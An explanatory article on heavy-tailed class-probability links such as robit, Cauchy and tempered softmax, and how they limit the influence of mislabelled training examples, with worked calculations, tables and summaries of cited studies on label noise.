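# Heavy-tailed class-probability models in classification and their effect on robustness to label noise

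## What are the tails of a classifier's probabilities, and why do wrong labels make them matter?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might classify a message as spam or legitimate mail, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers compute a score for every class, then use a fixed function to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Heavy-tailed class-probability models replace the usual function with one that gives a class with a very low score a small but not negligible probability. The main reason for this change is that training labels are often wrong, and the usual function produces a very large training loss when the model ignores some of those wrong labels.

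### From scores to probabilities

The raw score that a model gives a class is its activation, also known as a logit. The function that turns activations into probabilities is the link. (Strictly, statisticians reserve that name for the inverse function, which runs from probabilities back to scores.) The standard link is the softmax, which Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write as

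p_i = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_K))

for K classes with activations a_1 to a_K. With two classes the softmax reduces to the logistic function. Suppose a mail filter gives a message an activation of 7 for spam and 2 for legitimate. The probability of spam is e^7 / (e^7 + e^2), or 1 / (1 + e^(−5)), which is 0.993. Only the difference of 5 matters, so activations of 107 and 102 would produce the same answer.

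Training compares this output with the recorded label. The margin, m, is the activation of the labelled class minus the activation of the other class. For this message, m is +5 if the label is spam and −5 if it is legitimate. A negative margin means that the model gives the other class the higher activation. The filter's probability for the recorded label is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Messages with a margin of zero lie on the decision boundary.

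### What a wrong label costs

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, or logistic loss, which equals −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the recorded label. For the mail filter, this is log(1 + e^(−m)). Training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the total loss, and the gradient of the loss determines how much each example influences those changes. The gradient with respect to the margin m is −(1 − p), so an example that the model already fits has little influence, while one that it gets badly wrong has a gradient of size close to 1.

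| Margin | Probability of recorded label | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 10.00 | 0.99995 |
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 20.00 | 1.00 |

The lower rows show the exponential tail. Once the margin is well below zero, each further drop of one unit divides the probability by about 2.7 and adds 1 to the loss, so the loss grows without limit.

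Suppose a clerk has labeled an obvious spam message as legitimate, and the model's activations for it are 11 for spam and 1 for legitimate, giving a margin of −10. This message adds as much loss as roughly 1,490 messages fitted at a margin of +5, and its gradient offsets that of about 149 of them. As Amid and Anil (2019) describe in *Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss for Training Neural Nets with Noisy Data*, the boundary stretches to accommodate a single distant mislabeled example, potentially at the expense of examples that the model had classified correctly.

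In a linear model the imbalance can be worse. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *A robust logistic regression model* give the gradient with respect to the weights as (1 − p) times the input, with a sign set by the label. A mislabelled example far from the boundary often has large feature values, so both factors are large. Logistic regression can accommodate wrong labels by shrinking all its weights, which makes it less confident everywhere. But a corrupted example with an extreme input can force a weight down even when a larger weight would fit many ordinary examples better.

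Switching to another familiar loss may not help. *Making Convex Loss Functions Robust to Outliers using e-Exponentiated Transformation* (2019) points out that under any convex loss (one whose curve never bends downwards), the penalty for a misclassified example grows at least linearly as its margin becomes more negative. The hinge loss of support vector machines, for example, grows without limit, as cross-entropy does.

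### Heavy tails, and two things called temperature

A link has a heavy tail if the probability of the disfavoured class falls as a power of the margin's size, like 1/|m| or 1/m², rather than exponentially. The Student-t link has a heavy tail for two classes, and the tempered softmax has one for any number of classes. When the margin goes from −10 to −20 under the logistic function, the probability of the recorded label falls by a factor of about 22,000 and cross-entropy rises by 10. With a tail that falls as 1/|m|, the probability halves and cross-entropy rises by about 0.7.

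A heavy tail slows the growth of the loss but doesn't cap it. Capping it takes a separate change to the logarithm in the loss. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (Amid, Warmuth and Srinivasan, 2017) makes this separation explicit, with one parameter that controls whether the loss is bounded and another that controls the weight of the tail. *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (Amid, Warmuth and colleagues, 2019) keeps the same division in a later version for neural networks. Many experiments change both at once, which makes it easy to credit the tail with an effect of the cap, or the reverse.

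The term "heavy-tailed" has several other meanings in related work, none of which implies anything about a classifier's predicted probabilities. In probability theory, it describes any distribution whose tail decays more slowly than any exponential, a wider class than the power laws meant here. In machine learning, it can describe the input features. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) studies logistic regression on such features, where the gradients inherit heavy tails from the inputs even though the link is the ordinary logistic one. The term can also describe class frequencies, when a few classes are common and most are rare, or the random error in gradients during training.

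"Temperature" is also ambiguous. Ordinary softmax temperature rescales the activations. In Mattei and Loureiro's notation, the user multiplies all of them by a positive number β, the inverse temperature, which is equivalent to raising every class probability to the power β and renormalising. This does not change the ranking of the classes. At a temperature of 2 (β = 0.5), the probability assigned to a message at margin −10 rises from 0.000045 to 0.0067, the value it would otherwise have at −5. The tail still falls exponentially, but at half the rate, so the probability is back to 0.000045 at −20. The Tsallis temperature of the tempered softmax replaces the exponential function with one that has a power-law tail, which no rescaling of activations can reproduce.

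Ordinary temperature is mostly used for calibration, which means making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated filter gives messages a 0.9 chance of being spam, nine in ten of them are spam. Mattei and Loureiro note that neural networks are generally overconfident, and a higher temperature, fitted on fresh labelled data, reduces this overconfidence.

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But with noisy labels, the "true" probabilities in that definition are those of the recorded labels (the noisy posterior), so minimizing a proper loss trains a classifier to reproduce the labeling mistakes as well as the classes.

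### How labels go wrong

Labelling errors are common even in datasets that whole research fields rely on. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set of ImageNet, the standard image recognition dataset, from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of the images showed no object from any of the thousand classes. They did not relabel the training images. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report that their team spent about two years reviewing all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned office documents, including the training data, and judged around 10.5% of them wrong.

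The second figure includes the 3.84% of documents that belonged in a different category, the 5.17% that fitted no category, and the 1.49% that fitted more than one. Models of label noise normally assume that each mislabelled input has one true class but was recorded as another. This describes only the first group, which is little more than a third of these errors.

Label error rates also vary widely between datasets. In the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, 0.8% of the labels differ from the majority vote of human annotators. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports rates of 23.3% for a set of tweets labelled by sentiment and 48.7% for one labelled as hate speech or not. These questions are subjective, so an "error" may partly be a disagreement with the new labelling guidelines.

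How label errors are distributed matters as much as how many there are. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sets out the standard definitions. The simplest type is symmetric noise, in which a label changes with a fixed probability δ and is equally likely to become any of the other K − 1 classes. Data-entry slips come close to this, but symmetric noise is mostly used in experiments, since researchers can add it to a clean dataset at any rate they choose.

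In class-dependent noise, the chance of each label swap depends on the true class, so a table of probabilities called the transition matrix describes the noise completely. It arises where the border between two categories is vague. In the scanned documents, about 31% of the "letter" labels are wrong, many of them at the border with "memo", against 1.5% for résumés. In an extreme form, which *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls asymmetric noise, every flipped label goes to one similar class. Such systematic errors can defeat any remedy that relies on the model giving bad labels low probability. Larson and Leach found that the document errors recur in the same direction throughout the data, and that a model trained on them learns the mistaken convention and becomes confident in it. The margin of such an example is positive, so the tail of the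 link has no effect on it.

With input-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the particular example as well as its class. Annotators may mistake a dog for a cat in a low-contrast photograph but rarely do in a sharp one. Human annotators seem to err mainly in this way. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), 32 participants labeled remote-sensing images, and their mistakes clustered on certain categories and certain images. Wei and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), using labels they collected from paid online workers. One formal model of input-dependent noise is boundary-consistent noise, from *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), in which a label is most likely to be flipped where the true class is most uncertain.

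Finally, someone may corrupt labels on purpose. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes label flipping as an attack that gives chosen training examples wrong labels to make the model worse. Mail filters are a natural target because they learn from what users report. Bursztein (2018), drawing on experience in Google's anti-abuse team, wrote that the most common poisoning attack the team observed was polluting training data to shift a classifier's boundary. Such noise can do damage even when it is rare. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training set, led a vehicle classifier to mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks made up only about 3% of the data and misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by no more than about three points.

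Wrong labels of any of these kinds can also be divided by their distance from the decision boundary, and this distinction bears most directly on tails. A small-margin flip is a wrong label on an example near the boundary that clean data would produce, and a large-margin flip is one far from it. Amid and colleagues illustrate both with a tiny neural network that separates a disc of points from a ring around it. When the network is trained with the ordinary logistic loss, small-margin flips bend its boundary towards them, and large-margin flips also distort the boundary.

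The table above explains the effect of a wrong label far from the boundary. The effect of one near the boundary is less obvious, because a message at margin −2 incurs a loss of only about 2. But margins are measured in units of activation, not distance, so they can grow while the boundary stays in place. As the model becomes more confident about the well-separated messages, its weights increase. If all activations grow fivefold, the mislabelled message goes from −2 to −10. Under an exponential tail, the probability of its given label then becomes tiny, and the model can lower the loss either by becoming less confident everywhere or by bending the boundary around that message. Boundary-consistent noise consists largely of these small-margin flips, while symmetric noise produces flips both near and far from the boundary, and an attacker can choose either kind.

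Methods that discount improbable labels assume that those labels tend to be wrong. Guo (2026) tested this in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using the relabelled ImageNet validation images and 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. For 1,892 images, none of the 66 predicted the recorded label. Among those whose correct label the annotators could settle, 61% had a wrong recorded label, against 11.1% in the whole set. Picking the same number of images by the lowest average probability for the recorded label gave nearly the same result, 58%. The classifiers had not trained on these images, which makes wrong labels easier to detect than in training data, where a large network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it. Discounting improbable labels also gives less weight to images like the 39% that all 66 classifiers got wrong but whose labels were correct. About two-thirds of those images showed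 several labelled objects, and most of the others were just hard to recognise.

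## How does a Student-t link limit the influence of an outlying label?

The Student-t link comes from statistics, where its usual derivation starts from a hidden quantity. Let x be the features of an example, β the model's coefficients and u = x·β the score. A random error e shifts the score, and the label is 1 if the sum exceeds zero:

z = u + e, with label 1 if z > 0 and label 0 otherwise.

The distribution of e determines the link. Logistic errors give logistic regression, and normal errors give probit regression, the other standard model for two classes. Errors that follow Student's t distribution give the robit model,

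P(label = 1) = F_ν(u),

where F_ν is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The margin m equals u when the recorded label is 1 and −u when it is 0, so by symmetry the probability of the recorded label is F_ν(m) either way.

In this form, a heavy tail is an assumption about how labels arise. A label that contradicts a score of 10 requires an error larger than 10. Normal errors are almost never that large, so the model can only fit the label by changing the coefficients. Under a t distribution, such errors are uncommon but plausible, so the model can treat the label as the result of a large error instead of changing the coefficients to fit it.

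The density of the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom is proportional to (1 + e²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2). Far from zero it falls as |e|^(−(ν+1)), so the probability of a label that the model strongly contradicts falls as |m|^(−ν), with tail exponent ν. At ν = 1 the errors follow the Cauchy distribution and the link is 1/2 + arctan(m)/π, known as "cauchit" in statistical software. As ν goes to infinity the model becomes probit, which has a lighter tail than the logistic model.

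In *Robit Regression*, a 2002 preprint of a book chapter published in 2004, Liu credits the idea to two earlier works. In 1978, Mudholkar and George noticed that a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom has the same kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) as the logistic distribution. In 1993, Albert and Chib proposed a t link with 8 degrees of freedom and showed how to fit it by simulation. Liu added an analysis of robustness and a faster fitting algorithm.

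Liu also found that with ν = 7 and the margin divided by 1.5484, the robit curve stays within about 0.0006 of the logistic curve. The two links therefore differ substantially only in the tails. At a margin of −5, the logistic probability is 0.0067 and the robit probability is 0.0072. At −10 the robit probability is nearly four times the logistic one, and at −20 it is more than 900 times as large.

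### The influence of one misfitting example

Liu measures robustness by adding one example to the data with a tiny weight s, refitting, and dividing the change in the coefficients by s. As s shrinks to zero, this ratio approaches a fixed matrix, set by the rest of the data, times the gradient of the new example's log-probability. Multiplying that gradient by the fitted coefficients reduces it to a single number. For an example labelled 1 with score u, the number is

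u f(u) / F(u),

where f is the density of the errors and F their cumulative distribution function. A mislabelled example far from the boundary has a large negative u.

For the logistic link the expression equals u / (1 + e^u), which approaches u itself, so influence grows linearly with the score. For probit it approaches −u², so influence grows quadratically. For robit, u f(u) and F(u) both go to zero, and L'Hôpital's rule gives

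lim u f(u)/F(u) = lim [f(u) + u f′(u)] / f(u) = 1 + lim u f′(u)/f(u).

The t density satisfies f′(u)/f(u) = −(ν + 1)u / (ν + u²), so the last limit is −(ν + 1) and the whole expression tends to −ν. Liu's preprint gives the limit as ν + 1 because its derivation omits a minus sign and the 1 from the product rule. For the Cauchy link (ν = 1) at u = −10, the expression is −0.993, which is close to −ν = −1, not ν + 1 = 2. Liu's conclusion that the influence is bounded still holds.

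The table gives the size of u f(u)/F(u) for each link.

| Margin | Probit | Logistic | Robit, ν = 7, scale 1.5484 | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 25.9 | 4.97 | 4.47 | 0.97 |
| −10 | 101 | 10.0 | 6.10 | 0.99 |
| −20 | 401 | 20.0 | 6.75 | 1.00 |
| −100 | 10,001 | 100 | 6.99 | 1.00 |

The growth in the logistic column comes from the features x, which multiply the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin in a linear model and are usually large when the score is. The margin gradient itself never exceeds 1 for the logistic loss. Under a robit link, it shrinks as ν/|m|, which cancels the growth in x. For the Cauchy link, it is about 0.10 at a margin of −10 and 0.05 at −20.

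This cancellation occurs only if the score grows with the features. If an example has a very large value on a feature whose coefficient is close to zero, its score stays moderate, the margin gradient doesn't shrink, and the example can still have a very large influence on that coefficient. Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, use a similar one-number measure and note that this measure can be bounded even when the full influence is not.

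A Student-t link bounds an outlier's influence but does not remove it. An example at a margin of −1,000 affects a Cauchy fit about as much as one at −10, and a hundred such examples whose features point the same way have roughly a hundred times the effect of one. Statisticians call an estimator redescending if an outlier's influence falls to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. Robit regression fitted by maximum likelihood is not redescending for any ν, because the influence approaches ν instead of zero. Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, state a general theorem that no link function for ordered categories makes the influence redescend under maximum likelihood.

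The robit loss, −log F_ν(m), grows like ν log|m|, which is slow enough to bound the influence even though the loss has no cap.

### Weights that point to outliers

Liu fits the model with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the coefficients. The method treats each t-distributed error as a normal error whose variance differs from example to example. Each example i has a hidden weight τ_i, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1, and its error is normal with variance 1/τ_i, so a small τ_i allows a large error.

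The first step of each round computes the expected weight of every example, given its label and the current coefficients, together with an estimate of its hidden value z. The second step runs an ordinary weighted least-squares regression of those z values on the features. The rounds repeat until the coefficients settle. For an example with margin m the expected weight is

F_{ν+2}(m √(1 + 2/ν)) / F_ν(m).

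When the margin m is large and negative, the numerator falls as |m|^(−(ν+2)) and the denominator as |m|^(−ν), so the weight falls as 1/m². With the Cauchy link, an example's weight is 1.07 at a margin of +5, 0.14 at −2, and 0.0066 at −10. Under probit, every example has a weight of 1.

An example's influence on the fit is its weight times the gap between its estimated hidden value z and its score. This product equals the margin gradient f/F. At a margin of −10, the gap is about 15 under the Cauchy link and 10.1 under probit. But the Cauchy weight reduces the influence to 0.10, while the influence under probit remains 10.1.

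Fitting the model also produces the weights, with no extra computation, and a low weight marks an example whose label fits the model poorly. Liu demonstrates this on a small dataset that Finney published in 1947, with 39 observations of whether the blood vessels in a subject's skin constricted after a breath of a given volume and rate. The observations came from only three people, but Finney found no sign of differences between them and treated the 39 as independent. On a plot of log volume against log rate, a straight line nearly separates the two outcomes except for cases 4, 18 and 24. The same three cases stand out by their low fitted weights, and Pregibon had already found them influential in 1982 using other methods.

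Liu then asked whether the rate of breathing has a larger coefficient than the volume, and computed the posterior probability that it does, with and without the two most influential cases. (The text of the preprint calls these 4 and 8, but its figure labels them 4 and 18, which agrees with the weights.)

| Link | Log-likelihood | Probability, all 39 cases | Probability, two cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
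| Probit | −14.66 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Robit, ν = 7 | −14.65 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Robit, ν = 2 | −13.95 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Robit, ν = 1 | −12.55 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Two of the 39 cases shift the probit result by 0.31 but the Cauchy result by only 0.05. Robit with ν = 7 is barely more resistant than probit, so a link chosen to imitate the logistic curve offers little protection here. We can't tell from this example which result is right, because nobody knows whether the two odd cases are recording errors or real responses.

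### Choosing the degrees of freedom

Liu's proof of robustness assumes a known ν. When Liu tried to estimate ν from Finney's data, the likelihood kept rising as ν fell, and the algorithm stopped near ν = 0.11, at a log-likelihood of −10.62, only because the computation became numerically unstable. A rule that draws a line with all but three cases on the correct side and gives every label the same 3-in-39 chance of being wrong has a log-likelihood of −10.58. At very small ν the tail is so flat that the robit model behaves much like this rule, and so comes close to a model with an explicit flip rate.

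In *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, Koenker and Yoon (2006) recommend the Cauchy link for data with a few observations where the score makes one outcome look almost certain but the opposite is recorded. They suggest a minimum of roughly 500 observations to distinguish between values of ν. When ν is above about 6, the model is hard to distinguish from probit, and when ν is below about 0.2, the likelihood is hard to compute. Finney's data, with 39 cases, meet neither the suggested sample size nor the lower limit on ν.

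In their simulations, ν was harder to estimate when its true value was larger. With 500 observations and a true ν of 1, the median estimate over 500 simulated datasets was 1.01. With a true ν of 6, the median was 8.3 and the mean 14.5. A likelihood-ratio test distinguished ν = 1 from ν = 2 only about half the time with 500 observations and about 80% of the time with 1,000. Bayesian estimation avoids some of the extreme estimates, but its results depend on the prior. With 500 observations and a true ν of 1, nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 13% of the time under one prior and 3% under a slightly different one.

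A model can estimate probabilities well even when its estimate of ν is poor. When the true ν was 6, Koenker and Yoon's fitted model had an average worst-case error of 0.058 in its probabilities, compared with 0.136 for probit and 0.167 for the Cauchy link (ν = 1). If the true tails are moderate, fixing ν at 1 for safety can therefore produce larger errors than probit, which ignores heavy tails. When the true ν was 1, the Cauchy link had an error of 0.055 and probit had an error of 0.186.

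A low estimate of ν can also arise when no labels are wrong. Koenker and Yoon fitted the model to data recording which workers at a large American manufacturer quit within six months, and estimated ν at 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.93. The quitting dates had been simulated from a survival model for a class exercise, with no labels flipped. The heavy tail compensated for a mismatch between that model's shape and the standard links.

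### Changing the link or changing the loss

A heavy-tailed link is one of two ways to bound an outlier's influence that Hayashi and Eguchi compare. They prove that under maximum likelihood, influence is unbounded for any link whose error density falls at least exponentially fast, which includes logistic and probit. (The sentence after their lemma has "slower" where the lemma requires "faster".) This result does not apply to the Cauchy link because its tail is heavy.

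The other way is to keep the light-tailed link and replace the logarithm in the loss. One of their examples, the β-divergence loss, weights each example's gradient by a power of its label's probability, so improbable labels count for less. At β = 1 this loss is, up to a constant, the Brier score, the squared difference between the label and the predicted probability. Hayashi and Eguchi prove that influence is bounded for every β above zero, and their proof also implies that it goes to zero for extreme scores. With the logistic link and the Brier score, an example at a margin of −10 has a value of about 0.0009 on the scale of the table above, against 10 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.99 for the Cauchy link. A bounded loss can therefore reduce an outlier's influence toward zero without a heavy tail, while a Student-t tail under maximum likelihood only limits it.

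Their simulations vary the loss but not the link, so they do not compare the two remedies directly. In their contamination test, up to 20% of 400 training labels came from a model with its coefficients reversed, and the largest gain in test accuracy over maximum likelihood was only about 0.125 percentage points. The gain was small partly because the contamination is symmetric about the boundary, so it mostly shrinks the coefficients without rotating the boundary, which has little effect on accuracy.

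Odoom and Wang (2026) compare links directly in *Consistent and Scalable Variable Selection with Robust Link Functions*. They study how to find the few features that matter among many, as when a geneticist looks for the genes behind a disease. In one simulation, they used a probit model to generate 100 observations of 500 features, only four of which had any effect. They then corrupted a single observation, either by flipping its label or by taking an observation labelled 1 and setting its most important feature to −10, which pushed its true score to about −30. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions on new data, averaged over 50 simulated datasets with independent features.

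| Link | No outlier | One flipped label | One extreme feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Student-t, ν = 7 | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Logistic | 0.092 | 0.107 | 0.104 |
| Probit | 0.090 | 0.124 | 0.194 |

One observation with an extreme feature more than doubled the error of the probit model, even though probit was the true model for the other 99. The error with the Cauchy and ν = 3 links hardly changed. The flipped label raised the probit model's error less than the extreme feature did, but it raised the error of the other four models slightly more. With the flipped label, the ν = 7 link was no better than the logistic one. On clean data, the robust links increased the error only a little. Odoom and Wang also prove that their method selects the right features as the sample grows, but only for a fixed ν. They suggest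 choosing ν by cross-validation and leave the proof for an unknown ν to future work.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, extend the robit model to data spread over many machines, some of which may send false gradients because of a fault or an attack. To protect against these machines, rather than against wrong labels, their algorithm takes the median or a trimmed mean of each gradient coordinate across machines. For the trimmed mean, they bound the error in the robit coefficients by the sum of two terms, one that matches what a single machine holding all the data would achieve and one that grows with the fraction of corrupt machines. The bound assumes that the robit model generated the labels. Their experiments cover only softmax regression, so their remark that robit resists label flipping relies on Liu's earlier work.

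### More than two classes

Economists who model choices, such as how people travel to work, have extended the robit model to more than two classes. *A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel* (2019) presents the first multinomial robit model and reports that probit fails to recover the true coefficients when the errors are heavy-tailed.

In *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors*, Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) model how a person chooses among J options. One option serves as the base, and each of the others has a hidden value for how much better or worse it is than the base. Each hidden value is a score plus an error, and the J − 1 errors jointly follow a multivariate t distribution. The person picks the option with the highest hidden value, or the base if all the values are negative. A single degrees-of-freedom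 parameter, ν, controls how heavy the tails of all the errors are. Krueger and colleagues also propose a generalised version with a separate ν for each comparison with the base.

In a test on simulated choices by 10,000 people among four options, with tail exponents of 5, 3 and 1, the summed squared error of the fitted probabilities was 79.4 for multinomial probit, 16.0 for the single-ν model and 2.5 for the generalised model. The models also differed in their estimates of elasticities, which planners use. In one scenario, an attribute of an option was raised by 10% and the true elasticity of demand was 1.25. The estimate was 1.08 from probit, and 1.22 and 1.24 from the two robit models.

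Krueger and colleagues then fitted the models to 9,658 trips in London, made on foot, by bicycle, by public transport or by car. The single-ν model estimated ν at 2.23, which implies much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The generalised model estimated ν at 1.19 for cycling against driving, a very heavy tail, and at 18.5 for public transport against driving, which is nearly normal. Only 3.5% of the trips were by bicycle. Robit improved the log-likelihood on the training data by 196 with one extra parameter. On 1,000 new trips the improvement was 6.4, so the typical probability of the chosen option rose by about 0.6%. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the survey contains misreported trips, but they had no corrected labels. The better fit could equally come from choices that the measured features explain badly.

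The multinomial model is also harder to use than a softmax. Its class probabilities have no closed form, so Krueger and colleagues compute them by simulation, and each fit takes 100,000 random draws of the parameters. Predictions can depend on which option is the base, although the choice made no substantive difference in the London data. For a neural network with a thousand classes, the simulation would require a lot of computation. The tempered softmax avoids this by replacing the ordinary exponential with the Tsallis exponential.

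## How does the Tsallis family give softmax a power-law tail?

Amid and colleagues take the tempered softmax's replacement for the exponential from a one-parameter family of tempered logarithms and exponentials:

log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1) / (1 − t)

exp_t(x) = [1 + (1 − t)x]_+^(1/(1−t))

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero. Wherever exp_t is positive and finite, it is the inverse of log_t. In a link, the index t is the tail temperature, which Amid and colleagues write as t2 because their loss has a separate temperature, t1.

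At t = 1 both formulas divide by zero, but their limits as t approaches 1 are the ordinary logarithm and exponential. When t is close to 1, x^(1−t) is approximately 1 + (1 − t) log x, so log_t(x) is approximately log x. If we write n = 1/(1 − t), then exp_t(x) = (1 + x/n)^n, which approaches e^x as t approaches 1.

For t above 1, a large negative input gives

exp_t(−x) = 1 / (1 + (t − 1)x)^(1/(t−1)).

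When (t − 1)x is much larger than 1, the Tsallis exponential of −x falls as x to the power −1/(t − 1). It equals 1/(1 + x) at t = 2 and 1/(1 + x/2)² at t = 1.5. At x = 10, these are 0.091 and 0.028, while the ordinary exponential of −x is 0.000045.

When t is only slightly above 1, the function approaches a power law only at very large x. Amid and colleagues used t = 1.05 for ImageNet, which gives a tail exponent of 20. At x = 10 the function is 0.0003, nearly seven times the ordinary exponential but only about a hundredth of the value at t = 1.5. This link is heavy-tailed by definition, but it behaves much like softmax over the gaps between activations that usually occur.

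The power law can also be interpreted in terms of ordinary temperature. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) describes a result from physics in which averaging exponentials with different rates produces a tempered exponential. In the notation here, exp_t(−x) is the average of e^(−βx) when β follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance t − 1. β acts as a random inverse temperature, and its occasional small values keep e^(−βx) large. Liu's robit model similarly averages over gamma-distributed weights.

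### Below t = 1, exact zeros

For t below 1, exp_t(x) is zero whenever x ≤ −1/(1 − t). At t = 0, it is 1 + x, cut off at zero. A link built from such a function can give some classes a probability of exactly zero. The best-known example is sparsemax, at t = 0. The entmax family covers the range between sparsemax and softmax.

da Costa and Modenesi illustrate the sparse members with seven activations. The table adds the heavy-tailed link at t = 2.

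| Activation | Sparsemax (t = 0) | Entmax (t = 0.5) | Softmax (t = 1) | Tempered softmax (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.850 | 0.733 | 0.489 | 0.187 |
| 1.8 | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 | 0.165 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.109 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.136 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.131 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.123 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.113 |

Zeros are useful in attention, where a neural network weighs parts of its input and a zero shows which parts it ignored. They are a problem when labels are wrong, because the cross-entropy is infinite if the recorded label has probability zero. Sparse links therefore need a different loss. With two classes, sparsemax gives the class with the lower activation a probability of zero when the activations differ by as little as 1.

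### Origins in physics

*Possible Generalization of Boltzmann-Gibbs Statistics* (Tsallis, 1988) proposed the entropy (1 − Σ p_i^q) / (q − 1), up to a constant factor. It approaches the ordinary entropy −Σ p_i log p_i as q goes to 1. In statistical physics, the probabilities of a system's states maximise entropy for a given average energy. Under ordinary entropy, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−βE), where β is a constant, so the distribution is a softmax with activations −βE. Under the Tsallis entropy, a power replaces the exponential, and q determines whether the distribution has a power-law tail or a cut-off.

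Naudts (2002), in *Deformed exponentials and logarithms in generalized thermostatistics*, requires a deformed exponential to be convex and increasing, equal 1 at zero, and fall fast enough that the area under its left tail is finite. The last condition excludes t = 2, since the area under 1/(1 + x) is infinite. Classifiers can still use t = 2 and above because they sum over a finite number of classes instead of integrating over a continuous range. Amid and colleagues used values of t as high as 4 on handwritten digits.

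### The normaliser goes inside

The tempered softmax gives class i the probability

p_i = exp_t(a_i − λ),

where the normaliser λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For t above 1 and any finite set of activations, exactly one λ does this, because the sum falls steadily from infinity to zero as λ rises. With the ordinary exponential, subtracting λ is equivalent to dividing by e^λ, which is why the softmax is normally written as a fraction. With a tempered exponential the two differ, because exp_t(a + b) is not exp_t(a) times exp_t(b).

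Dividing exp_t values by their sum gives probabilities that change when a constant is added to every activation. At t = 2, for example, activations of 0 and −4 give exp_t values of 1 and 0.2, and so probabilities of 0.833 and 0.167. Subtracting 10 from both activations changes the probabilities to 0.577 and 0.423, although the gap is still 4. Adding 2 to both instead makes the first exp_t value infinite. Subtracting λ from each activation before applying exp_t gives 0.809 and 0.191 in all three cases, because adding a constant to every activation raises λ by the same constant.

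Tsallis's formula normalises by division. Tsallis noted that in the limit where the generalised exponential becomes the ordinary one, adding the same constant to every score no longer changes the probabilities. Naudts instead put the normaliser inside the generalised exponential. In 2010, Ding and Vishwanathan brought the heavy-tailed members of the family to classification with t-logistic regression, which keeps the ordinary logarithm in the loss. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* later generalised their method by tempering the logarithm as well.

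Apart from special cases, λ has no closed form. At t = 2 the condition is

1/(1 + λ − a_1) + … + 1/(1 + λ − a_K) = 1,

and clearing the fractions leaves a polynomial of degree K in λ. Two classes give a quadratic, but a thousand classes give a polynomial of degree 1,000. The problem is still much easier than the simulation that multinomial robit requires, because there is one equation in one unknown per example, however many classes there are.

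### Finding the normaliser step by step

Amid and colleagues give a fixed-point algorithm for t above 1. It relies on an identity that shows what division does to a tempered exponential:

exp_t(x) / Z = exp_t(Z^(t−1) x + log_t(1/Z)).

Dividing by Z adds the required constant inside exp_t, but also multiplies the activation by Z^(t−1). The algorithm cancels this stretch by shrinking the activations beforehand. The right amount of shrinking depends on Z, which in turn depends on the shrunken activations, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the two are consistent.

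For activations of 2 and −2 at t = 2, the steps are as follows.

1. Subtract the largest activation, μ = 2, from both. This leaves 0 and −4.
2. Apply exp_t and add the results to get Z = 1 + 1/5 = 1.2.
3. Multiply the original 0 and −4 by Z^(1−t), which is 1/1.2. This gives 0 and −3.333.
4. Compute Z again from the new values: 1 + 1/4.333 = 1.2308.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, always rescaling the original 0 and −4. Z becomes 1.2353, then 1.2360, and settles at √5 − 1 = 1.2361.
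6. Set λ = μ − log_t(1/Z), which here is √5, or 2.236.

The probabilities are then exp_t(2 − 2.236) = 0.809 and exp_t(−2 − 2.236) = 0.191.

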